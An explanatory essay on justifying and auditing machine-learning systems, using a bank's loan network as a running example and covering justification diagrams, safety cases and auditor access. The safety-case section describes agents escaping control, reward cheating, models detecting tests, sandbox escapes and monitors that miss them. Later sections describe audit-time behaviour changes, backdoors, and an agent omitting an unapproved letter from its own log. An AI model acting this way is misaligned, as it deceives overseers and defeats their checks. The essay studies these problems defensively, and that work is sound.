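The test report on version 7 gives the bank a reason to use its network only if the 1,400 mistakes on old loans reliably indicate how the network will perform on new applicants. The bank has to argue for this link separately. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts, and engineers have since turned his scheme into diagrams for justifying software.

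Suppose the bank claims that version 7 will be wrong on about 7% of new loans. In Toulmin's terms, the data are the facts offered in support of the claim, here the 1,400 errors on 20,000 test loans. The warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, here that a network's error rate on loans it has never seen is a good estimate of its error rate on new ones. If someone doubts the warrant, the bank needs backing for it, such as the statistical theory of random samples. A qualifier gives the strength of the claim, for example "very probably, to within 0.4 percentage points". A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail despite the data, for example if the network had seen the test loans during training or a recession had changed who applies.

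Separating the parts helps because critics can attack each of them. A critic who thinks the engineers miscounted the errors is disputing the data. Another might accept the count but object that the bank has no outcomes for applicants it refused. That objection disputes the warrant, and recounting the errors won't answer it. Test reports usually give the data and the claim but leave out the warrant.

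### Justification diagrams

In 2016, Thomas Polacsek adapted Toulmin's scheme into a diagram for critical systems, where a failure could do serious harm. *Improving Confidence in Experimental Systems through Automated Construction of Argumentation Diagrams* (2017), by Duffau, Camillieri and Blay-Fornarino, built on that work. In their version, an actor uses evidence and follows a strategy to reach a conclusion that holds within a stated restriction. The bank's credit-risk team (the actor) used the network and the test loans (the evidence) to count errors on unseen loans (the strategy). It concluded that the error rate is 7%, for personal loans only (the restriction). A conclusion can serve as evidence for a further step, so a chain of steps can lead from individual files to a general claim.

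People drew these diagrams by hand, which becomes impractical when a project involves thousands of experiments. Duffau and colleagues therefore designed software that builds the diagram as the work proceeds. Whenever someone adds a result to the experiment database, the database sends a message to an "argumentation engine", which turns the message into a new step in the diagram and checks that the diagram is still consistent.

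They applied the design to ROCKFlows, a system that recommends a machine learning method for a user's data. ROCKFlows ranks methods using experiments on more than 100 datasets and 60 algorithms. The engine has to check that each ranking uses all the measurements from the same kind of evaluation, so that nobody can leave out an algorithm's bad runs. The check only covers runs entered in the database. If the bank's engineers trained 20 networks and entered one, the diagram would be consistent but misleading.

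The other application was at AXONIC, which makes nerve-stimulation devices to treat conditions such as epilepsy and chronic pain. Medical regulations require the company to complete and document each stage of development before starting the next. *From justification requirements elicitation to their continuous production* (Duffau, 2018) describes how the company used two kinds of diagram. A pattern diagram sets out the justifications that a standard or the company's own rules require, and an ordinary justification diagram contains the ones the company has produced. Comparing the two shows which required justifications are missing.

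The company had about a dozen people, but the pattern for its main quality standard and four related standards drew on 184 documents and contained 300 pieces of evidence and 175 conclusions. Duffau, Polacsek and Blay-Fornarino (2018) argue in *Support of Justification Elicitation* that so many documents are hard to manage and to assess for soundness. They used the diagrams to identify the necessary and sufficient documentation.

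At first, the company considered the diagrams a good starting point but "yet another way to abstract". It wanted software to produce and check the justifications, so Duffau connected the diagrams to the project management and testing software its engineers already used. The reported feedback was positive, but it is weak evidence that other companies would benefit, because Duffau was also the company's lead developer.

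### Justifying instead of explaining

DevOps is the practice of developing and running software in one continuous, largely automated cycle. In a talk titled *Justification diagrams in a DevOps context*, Mosser and Blay-Fornarino (2021) argued that software teams need to justify how they release software, not explain it. They use "justify" to mean showing that the release process is "just, right and reasonable".

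Mosser and Blay-Fornarino's main example was a project to train a model that would help doctors judge the risk of suicide. The researchers wanted to collect conversations with patients from emergency units in Switzerland and Belgium, and needed approval from three ethics committees. The process was slow, and meetings in Switzerland lasted several days. The committees had to decide whether the plan for collecting and protecting the conversations was acceptable. An explanation of the model could not have helped them, because nobody had trained it yet. Mosser and Blay-Fornarino expected a justification diagram to strengthen the plan and make the researchers more confident in defending it, even if no computer could run it.

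They also wanted to bring such requirements into the tools that programmers use. For example, if a programmer wrote code that saves patients' records to a remote database, the editor could warn that the records are not anonymised. The programmer would then learn of the committees' condition before any data leaked. This was still a goal at the time, but their preliminary work included extracting diagrams from the automated checks that software projects already run. Software can identify these checks, but the team usually has to supply the reason for each one.

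### jPipe

In *Creating and Operationalizing Justification Models Using jPipe*, Mosser, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) present a small language for writing these diagrams as text, which a compiler turns into a picture. Its four elements are evidence, strategies, sub-conclusions and a final conclusion. They kept the language simpler than Toulmin's scheme and the Goal Structuring Notation, a common format for safety arguments, because engineers new to these formats may see much of the detail as needless.

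| Toulmin | Duffau and colleagues | Mosser and Blay-Fornarino | jPipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Conclusion | Conclusion | Conclusion or sub-conclusion |
| Data | Evidence | Support | Evidence |
| Warrant | Strategy | Strategy | Strategy |
| Backing | None | Rationale, such as a standard | None |
| Qualifier | Restriction | Domain | None |
| Rebuttal | None | None | None |

The correspondence is approximate. For instance, a restriction limits where a conclusion applies, whereas Toulmin's qualifier states how certain the conclusion is. None of the three formats has an element for a rebuttal, so an engineer who doubts a conclusion has no obvious place to record that doubt.

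In the tutorial's example, the conclusion is that a data science notebook, a document that mixes text with code, can be shared. One sub-conclusion, that the code quality is fair, comes from checking the code against Python's style rules. The strategy for the other, that the "execution environment is reproducible", is to verify that the code runs in order from top to bottom. That inference is weak, because a notebook can run in order on one computer and fail on another with different library versions. The compiler still accepts the diagram, because it checks that the elements fit together, not that a strategy is good enough for its conclusion.

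jPipe can merge diagrams by different people, such as one on reproducibility by a data scientist and one on code quality by a developer. It also supports patterns, and rejects a diagram that leaves part of its pattern unfilled. Finally, it can generate commands that run the checks automatically whenever the code changes. Sun (2024), in *A Study of Justification on Jupyter Notebook Quality & Fairness*, turned 12 recommended practices for notebooks into diagrams and then into such checks. Blay-Fornarino's MUSCAT research group, in *Mastering ML practices and operations*, lists the automatic production of justifications among its research aims.

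### An argument for the loan model

The bank could write the case for version 7 in jPipe's style as follows:

```
justification release_v7 {
  conclusion release is "The bank may use version 7 for personal loans"
  strategy policy is "Check each condition in the lending policy"
  policy supports release

  evidence weights is "Weights of version 7"
  evidence test_loans is "20,000 test loans"
  evidence server_file is "Network file on the server"
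  evidence input_list is "List of the network's 20 inputs"

  sub-conclusion accurate is "Version 7 is wrong about 7% of the time"
  strategy count is "Count errors on loans the network has not seen"
  weights supports count
  test_loans supports count
  count supports accurate
  accurate supports policy

  sub-conclusion threshold is "A threshold of 0.25 earns the most"
  strategy profit is "Compare profits on unseen loans at ten thresholds"
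  weights supports profit
  test_loans supports profit
  profit supports threshold
  threshold supports policy

  sub-conclusion same_file is "The server runs the file that the bank tested"
  strategy hashes is "Compare the two content hashes"
  weights supports hashes
  server_file supports hashes
  hashes supports same_file
  same_file supports policy

  sub-conclusion inputs is "Ethnicity is not an input"
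  strategy read is "Read the list of inputs"
  input_list supports read
  read supports inputs
  inputs supports policy
}
```

In June, an engineer learns that the bank copied some old loan files under new numbers when it merged two branch systems. The March script ensured that no loan number appeared in both the training and test data, but it could not detect the copies, so 5,000 of the 20,000 test loans also appear in the training data under other numbers.

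To find out what this affects, the engineer follows the `supports` lines upward from `test_loans`.

| Conclusion | After the discovery | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 is wrong about 7% of the time | Unsupported | Count the errors on the other 15,000 test loans |
| A threshold of 0.25 earns the most | Unsupported | Compare profits again on the same 15,000 loans |
| The server runs the file that the bank tested | Stands | Nothing |
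| Ethnicity is not an input | Stands | Nothing |
| The bank may use version 7 for personal loans | Unsupported | Decide again when the new results are in |

A conclusion can still be true after losing its support. Suppose the new count finds that version 7 is wrong on 5.5% of the copied loans and 7.5% of the others. That is 275 + 1,125 = 1,400 errors, the same total as in March. Approving everybody would be wrong on about 8%, so half of the network's apparent advantage came from loans it had already seen, but the threshold might still be right.

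The engineer could also have used a provenance graph to trace the test loans to the test report. The diagram adds the claims that depended on the report, including the claim about the threshold, which a manager might otherwise not have connected with a data problem. Neither record would have revealed the copies. Every file in the argument existed and was unaltered, and jPipe would have accepted the diagram in March and again in June. Two strategies relied on the false assumption that the network had not seen the test loans. The bank could now add a check that compares borrowers, amounts and dates before every release.

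### The concepts behind the choices

The diagram also doesn't define "wrong". The bank counts a decision as wrong if it disagrees with a label, and the labels depend on how the bank defines a default. In *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022) argue for documenting how key concepts drive and support design and engineering decisions.

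Suppose a bank records a default after three missed payments, and a borrower misses three while she is in hospital, then pays everything she owes. The default label is right if a default means breaking the agreed schedule, but wrong if it means a loan that costs the bank money. The bank could write that it wants to avoid losses and uses three missed payments as a proxy for them. A reviewer could then ask how many of the 8,000 recorded defaults led to a loss. If 2,000 of those borrowers eventually repaid in full, a quarter of the recorded defaults did not lead to losses, and an error rate measured against these labels is a poor guide to the bank's losses.

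The document would also help with other choices, such as how seriously to treat a missed payment. A bank that wants to avoid losses should treat one on a large loan as more serious than one on a small loan, but a bank that cares about punctuality might not. In jPipe, "three missed payments are a good sign of a loss" could be a sub-conclusion with its own evidence. Writing down a concept does not make it right, but applicants and regulators need to know about it before they can dispute it.

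### AMLAS and safety cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Safety cases are common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). A jPipe diagram could form part of an assurance case, but a full case also covers the machine around the software and the people who use it.

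In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It guides engineers through the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component. There are six stages, each of which produces documents and a section of the argument. For a car that detects pedestrians, they would go roughly as follows:

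1. Scoping. The team states what the whole car must do to be safe, such as stopping for people on a crossing, and which part of that task depends on the network.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns this into measurable demands on the network, such as detecting a person 50 metres away, including in rain and at dusk.
3. Data. The team specifies what the data must contain and argues that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
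4. Learning. The team trains the network, records its choices and tests the network on data held back for that purpose.
5. Verification. The network is tested against the requirements on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment. The team installs the network in the car, tests it there and plans what should happen when conditions differ from those it assumed.

AMLAS relies on arguments about the data and the tests. It gives no reason for any individual weight, so it does not fill the gap that Aravantinos and Diehl identified. It also keeps verification data separate from the developers, which would have helped the bank, whose engineers both chose the test loans and reported the result. But a separate team that drew its loans from the same merged system could have picked up the same copies.

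The procedure is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because people use it for tasks that its developers never listed. Buhl and colleagues still think safety cases could be useful for the most capable "frontier" models, both to companies regulating themselves and to governments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about such cases as only beginning.

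### OpenAI's proposal for training

A model can also do harm before anyone deploys it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, and the tasks may involve running programs and using other computers. After several incidents in which its agents got out of control, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for this kind of training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

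According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three areas. To train models to behave as intended, developers should avoid rewarding them for cheating on tasks and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. To contain models, developers should use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own isolated test environments and find gaps before a model does. To monitor models, developers should look for misbehaviour as it happens and be able to pause the run automatically. The guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions in a form nobody can edit. They do not cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

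In the review described by *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would examine the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable, including in their performance reviews, for the safety case and the response to any incident. Developers should also be able to trace forward from a misaligned model to every later use of it, such as generating data or grading other models, as the bank did from its faulty cleaning code.

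A safety case needs an argument that the safeguards are enough. Suppose a developer attacks its test environment 300 times and never escapes. If the true chance of escape were 1% per attempt, 300 failures would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. So the test can't rule out a rate near 1%, which would mean about 1,000 escapes in a run with 100,000 attempts. A monitor that caught 99% of them would miss about 10. The developer needs more evidence, or an argument that few attempts in training would be as determined as those in the test. It would also have to argue that a model able to escape would not be unusually good at avoiding the monitor.

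In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company had also concluded that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The announcement shows that OpenAI has adopted the process, but not that its arguments are sound.

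### Whether the evidence belongs to the release

A safety case can also fail because the evidence is about a different version of the system. Azarang sets out four conditions for relying on a test when a team moves an AI system from one environment to another, for example from testing to public use. These conditions matter most for systems with many parts that can change, such as the bank's agent for handling loan applications.

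- Artifact continuity: the bank deploys exactly the software package that it tested, which it can confirm by comparing content hashes.
- Behavioural continuity: everything that shapes the agent's behaviour is also the same. This includes the source code, the version of the language model, the instructions, the settings for searching documents, the definitions of its tools, the runtime settings and the environment.
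- Evidence continuity: the test results come from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Authority continuity: someone entitled to approve the release approved this system for this use, after seeing the evidence.

Suppose the bank tests the agent on Monday, and its supplier replaces the language model on Tuesday. The bank's own package still has the same hash, so artifact continuity holds, but behavioural continuity does not. If the bank then cites Monday's results for Tuesday's agent, it also breaks evidence continuity. If a manager approved the release on Sunday, before any results existed, the release lacks authority continuity.

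Some parts, such as the server address, should differ between testing and use. Requiring identical records would block every release, so Azarang lists in advance which parts must match and which may differ. Version 7 by itself needs none of this, since it is a fixed file without instructions or tools. Azarang accepts that ordinary hashes are enough when the parts cannot change separately.

If the bank identified the agent's configuration by a hash computed from it, the hash would change automatically when somebody changed a setting, whereas somebody would have to remember to update a name like "version 12". In the case that prompted the study, every hash in a team's release file was correct, but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

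Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms to find out which records they create by default. Twenty were for building and releasing software, and 27 were for running models and agents.

| Record created by default | Software release platforms (of 20) | Model and agent platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the software package or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
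| Provenance | 0 | 11 |
| Hash of the full behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

Two of the model and agent platforms offered an optional partial hash of the configuration. Sixteen of the 27 kept numbered versions of the configuration by default, which is useful but less reliable. On Vercel, for instance, a deployment never changes, but a team's routing rules can change which language model answers its requests. A bank using one of these platforms would therefore have to build its own record to prove that it had tested the agent it deployed.

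The second part of the study examined whether projects could prove what they claimed about their releases. Azarang grades a release process from 0 to 4. Level 0 has no check, level 1 requires a person's approval, and level 2 requires an automated test to pass. At level 3 the test result is tied to a content hash, and at level 4 the approval also refers to that hash. Fifteen public GitHub projects had adopted tools for signing statements about their builds, and their release scripts implied level 3.

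Azarang could check only seven of the 15, and five of those had achieved level 3. The other two published files with hashes, but Azarang could find no signed statements for those files. Of the eight that Azarang could not check, seven published only source code on GitHub, with no built files to examine. Their signed statements may exist on other sites, where Azarang did not look. Five of seven is encouraging, but seven is a very small number of projects. Even if they had been a random sample of such projects, the true share achieving level 3 could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

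The study is a preprint by a single author. Anthropic's Claude helped produce the grades, and a second round of grading took place without access to the first. The two rounds agreed on the level achieved by only 19 of the 30 projects in the full sample, although both identified the same five successes. After an outside check found that some projects had no built files, Azarang changed a rule, and the change moved nine grades to "undetermined". The platform survey covers what companies document rather than what their software does. One platform that records such a hash by default would be enough to disprove the survey's main result.

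The continuity conditions are necessary for a good justification but far from sufficient. The bank's release of version 7 could have met all four in March. The bank deployed the network it had tested, the report was about that network, and the manager approved it afterwards. But the test was flawed, because the network had been trained on a quarter of the test loans.

### Doubts, costs and reviewers

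Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, since people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her objection. A fire destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers.

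One remedy is to record reasons for doubt, called defeaters, alongside the argument. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes three kinds, which concern the claim, the evidence and the inference. At the bank, somebody might object that the network was wrong on 10% of the loans made since March, which would be evidence against the claim. An objection that the engineers miscounted the errors would cast doubt on the evidence. An objection that the count is correct but the network had been trained on some of the loans would cast doubt on the inference. The team then has to answer each doubt with evidence or mark it as unresolved.

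If someone had written in March that the same loan could appear under two numbers, an engineer could have checked in an afternoon. But nobody can record a doubt they haven't thought of, and a hurried team could list three easy doubts, answer them and appear thorough. It therefore makes sense for people outside the team to write some of the defeaters, and to keep the unanswered ones in the version managers see. jPipe would need a new element for this.

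A more practical objection is that justification takes a lot of work. AXONIC's 184 documents for a dozen employees suggest how much a full set of justifications can require, and the bank's diagram would grow if it included every doubt. Generated checks and reusable patterns reduce the work, but they also make it tempting to include whatever a computer can check easily. Verifying that a test report exists is much easier than verifying that its loans resemble next year's applicants. A bank should put most of its effort into the few steps whose failure would change the decision, which for version 7 are the two that depend on the test loans.

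Software can only partly help with evidence that doesn't support the claim. Azarang cites John Rushby, who divides doubts about an assurance case into logical ones, which automated checking can settle, and others that need "human experience and insight". For example, a compiler can find a conclusion that has no evidence, but a person has to notice that running a notebook in order does not make its environment reproducible.

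Independent reviewers are more likely to notice such gaps than the people who wrote the argument, but only if they examine the evidence themselves. Suppose three managers each have a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, and any of them can veto the release. All three will miss it 12.5% of the time if their judgments are independent, but every time if they all rely on the same summary that omits the flaw. The managers in OpenAI's proposal also work for the company that wants to train the model, so their independence is limited even with a veto. An independent adviser also endorsed the Nimrod case. A reviewer of the bank's network would need the loan files as well as the diagram, because only comparing the files could have revealed the copies.

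## What an outside auditor can establish

Auditability is the ability of someone outside the development team to check claims about a system. Suppose the banking supervisor wants to know whether version 7 treats applicants lawfully, and the bank sends its test report and the diagram behind the release, both of which it wrote itself. The bank's mistake over the copied loans was honest, but a dishonest bank could have sent documents that looked just as good. Auditability therefore depends on what the supervisor can examine besides the bank's own account.

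### An actor and a forum

The political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted by Brandes, defined accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) identifies four choices in this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

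In Maria's case, none of these choices is obvious. According to Cooper and colleagues, the accountable party need not have caused the harm directly, and may be whoever can explain it or pay for it. The law could therefore hold the bank accountable for a network it bought from a supplier. The forum might be the supervisor, a court, Maria herself, a consumer group acting for her, or a journalist, and their powers differ. A consumer group that could run the network might prove that it discriminates, but couldn't order the bank to stop using it. A court could, but it usually depends on the evidence the two sides bring.

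The forum also needs a standard. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an audit as a structured comparison of an organisation's conduct with a preset baseline, such as a technical specification, a law or a voluntary set of ethical principles. An auditor cannot say whether the network is fair until somebody has chosen a measure of fairness.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) illustrate this in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* with an American model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements can be true. In an invented example, a bank receives loan applications from 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group A and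 20 in group B would default. In both groups, 60% of the people the bank refuses would have defaulted, compared with 10% of those it approves, so a refusal indicates the same risk in either group. For these figures to hold, the bank must refuse 80 people in group A, including 32 of the 50 who would have repaid, and 20 people in group B, including 8 of the 80 who would have repaid. It therefore turns away 64% of reliable borrowers in A and 10% in B. Whether the bank passes the audit depends on which measure is used, so the auditor needs a record of which one the bank chose and why.

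### Reviewability, stage by stage

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records that a forum needs to assess it. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges ask whether an official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and avoided even the appearance of bias. With a few exceptions, they do not ask whether the outcome was right. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues extend this approach, but not the legal rules, to private companies. They divide automated decision-making into four stages.

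Commissioning covers everything that brings a system into being: defining the problem, assessing the likely effects and buying products or services. The bank would keep its contracts, its assessment of risks to applicants, and the minutes of the meeting at which managers decided to replace their old rule with a network. The contracts affect what an auditor can see later. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the software was another company's intellectual property. The bank could avoid this by requiring suppliers to allow audits.

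Model building covers collecting the data, preparing it, training and testing. Many of these records would already be in the bank's provenance graph, but Cobbe and colleagues also want records of human decisions, including the options engineers considered and dropped, and managers' approvals. If the engineers tried a label based on actual losses and abandoned it because the figures arrived too late, an auditor should be able to learn both facts from the records.

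At the decision-making stage, the bank records how it deployed the network, how people used it and what followed from each decision. These records have to show what actually happened, because practice often differs from the manual. Suppose the manual requires a loan officer to read every application the network narrowly refuses. If the log shows one officer confirming 400 refusals in an hour, the officer did not read those applications. The follow-up records would include Maria's letter and any report the bank sent to a credit bureau.

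Investigation covers audits and disclosures. The bank would keep the findings of earlier audits, what it did about them, and a record of what information it disclosed and to whom. The supervisor could then see whether the bank had known about a problem and failed to act on it.

With these records, a reviewer can find many faults without understanding the network. Daniel's refusal rested on a false income, which would be enough to condemn it under the English approach. Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that reviewers can assess whether a system used irrelevant facts by examining the chosen inputs, the training data, the inferences and the outputs. The list of inputs alone is not enough, since a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity.

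Cobbe and colleagues want reviewable systems to provide information that is relevant to the particular forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, so reviewability does not require recording everything. A supervisor who asks why the threshold is 0.25 may be worse off with 40,000 training log entries than with a two-page memo. Cobbe and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what meets that description. This is sensible given how much systems differ, but it also lets an organisation leave out whatever would embarrass it.

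### Outputs, documents, weights and people

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this level of access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. Documentation, by contrast, might describe a different system from the one deployed.

Suppose the supervisor submits 5,000 applications to a bank whose network uses postcodes, then resubmits them with different postcodes, and no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions were 0.06%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9994^5,000, or about 5%. The supervisor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.06% for applications like these, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

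Random queries are bad at finding rare behaviour. If somebody had planted a backdoor that one application in a million sets off, 10,000 random queries would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Engineers can also program software to behave differently during an audit. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 as an example. The supervisor should therefore submit some applications through the ordinary website and compare the network's answers with the scores that real applicants received.

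*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's weights, intermediate values and gradients. An auditor can use the gradients to work out which change to an input would move the output most, and so search for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data, documentation, deployment details and results of internal tests. It helps auditors scrutinise how developers built the system and choose better tests.

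The two papers are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other argues that auditors need more, but they use some terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues put code and methodology outside it. A reader who learns only that an audit was "white-box" may not know what the auditors saw, so Casper and colleagues recommend disclosing the access and methods behind every audit.

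| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish about the bank | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the network treats the applications submitted | Rare behaviour, where the network came from, and whether real applicants get the same network |
| Documents and logs | Which steps the bank recorded, and whether the records agree with each other | Whether the records are true and complete |
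| Weights | Whether the file matches the recorded hash, and how it behaves in unlimited private tests | Why the bank chose the label and the threshold |
| Staff | The reasons behind choices, and where to look for anything missing from the log | Whether people remember accurately and answer honestly |

The value of each kind of access depends on the system. For a network with 3,457 weights, the weights may add little to what an auditor can learn from queries, since Liu and Yang's language model did as well without them. But holding the file lets the supervisor test the network without the bank watching, even after the bank has moved on to version 8. Neither outputs nor weights would have revealed the copied test loans, but an employee who remembered the branch merger could have told the auditor to look for them.

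Even complete logs may not show which part of a system was responsible for an outcome. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) studied film and product recommendations. Its film system uses nine search methods, each of which proposes up to 200 films. In one version, software merges the lists, keeps the best 200 films, ranks them and displays ten. For one user, *Mary Poppins* came 15th and so did not appear, although seven of the methods had proposed it. Switching off one of the two methods that had not proposed it made no difference. But with three other methods already off, and the film still missing, switching off that same method moved *Mary Poppins* up to sixth, because the method had been supporting competing films.

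Li and colleagues rerun every later step after each change to the system. Across 258,809 cases, switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the components that their method counted as responsible. The figure is low partly because they count a component as responsible if it becomes decisive after other changes that leave the outcome the same. An auditor who only wants to know whether one change would have altered the outcome does not need this definition. Either way, the auditor has to be able to run the system and agree with its owner beforehand on which changes count.

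### Why a company's own log cannot show that nothing is missing

Suppose the bank claims that an employee approves every refusal letter its loan agent sends. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) requires the bank to specify several things before an auditor assesses this claim: the policy and its version, the letters and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict may be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

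An auditor who reads only the audited party's log can never safely conclude that the records support a claim such as "the agent sent no letter without approval". Suppose the log lists letters A and B, each with an approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent letter C without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same either way, so the auditor must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent C, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

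Hashes and signatures can expose later edits to log entries, but they cannot reveal letter C, which never had an entry. The auditor needs a record that the audited party does not control, such as the log of a mail server that every letter must pass through. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server has delivered four from the agent's account. The fourth email still does not prove that the agent broke the rules, because a person might have used the same account.

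A claim that every letter was approved is easier to disprove than to support. One letter without an approval disproves it, provided that the record of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor has to establish that no letter lacked an approval. The approvals also need to be recorded independently of the agent. If the agent's own chat window logs that an employee clicked "yes", the agent has written the evidence of its own permission. Zhao and colleagues want a separate server to record the approval, together with the recipient and the exact attachment. No such record can establish whether the employee understood what they were approving.

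The proof assumes the independent record is accurate. A mail server run by another team at the bank may not be independent enough, because both teams answer to the same managers. Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on a working agent, but they cite a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Many systems lack even the weaker protection. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed produced records that would reveal tampering.

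### A valid record, a useful record and a true one

An auditor who has the complete log may still find the individual records useless. Brandes distinguishes four properties of a decision record. Conformance means that the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other, which software can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record is true, and nobody can establish this from the record alone. Merits concern whether the decision was right.

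Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and faithful. A reader should be able to use it to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. A record can be sufficient even if the decision is wrong. If Daniel's record gives his income as 3.2, the rule as "refuse above 0.25" and an address for complaints, he can use it to get the wrong refusal overturned.

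To illustrate what software can check, Brandes invented three records and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. The format's standard check rejected the 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had empty answers, missing specialised fields or parts that contradicted each other. Three additional checks caught those defects. Brandes wrote the format, the defects and the checks, so these numbers do not estimate how often such software would catch errors in real records.

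Individual examples from the study are better evidence. The format check accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer a reader's questions were blank. Another altered record passed every check even though it described a disputed decision as unanimous. A third accurately described a decision that misapplied its own rule. It also passed, but a reader could find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

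Brandes also examined real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict someone's content or account, and to send a version of it to a public database. Brandes graded one statement from each of 25 platforms on ten questions.

| Question | Does the database have a field for it? | Answered in full (of 25) | Answered in part |
|---|---|---|---|
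| What did somebody assert, and who? | Partly | 7 | 18 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 | 1 |
| On what material did the platform decide? | Yes | 7 | 18 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Yes | 7 | 18 |
| What was the result, where and for how long? | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| What does the result not establish? | Partly | 0 | 5 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | No | 1 | 0 |
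| Can anyone repeat the decision? | No | 0 | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can anyone challenge it? | No | 0 | 0 |

Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The zeros in the last row may arise because the database has no field for how to seek redress. The law requires platforms to give the affected user this information, so users may well have received it even though the public did not.

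The sample contains only 25 of the database's 4.7 billion statements, 23 of them from a single day. Brandes, the study's only author, checked grades that a language model had produced. Under a stricter reading of the grading rule, 24 statements rather than 18 would have lacked an explanation. The study shows that making a field compulsory does not guarantee an answer, but it doesn't establish how common empty reasons are.

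### What people do when they know records count

Keeping records may change how people behave. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of companies that track office attendance by recording when employees tap their cards at the door. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", or tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon then set a minimum visit of two hours. The attendance log may have stayed accurate throughout while what it measured changed.

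They also surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47 said it also kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight said keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. One participant said colleagues had become more serious about documentation.

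Twenty-three participants said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Sixteen said their organisation had to record information it would rather not record. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audits.

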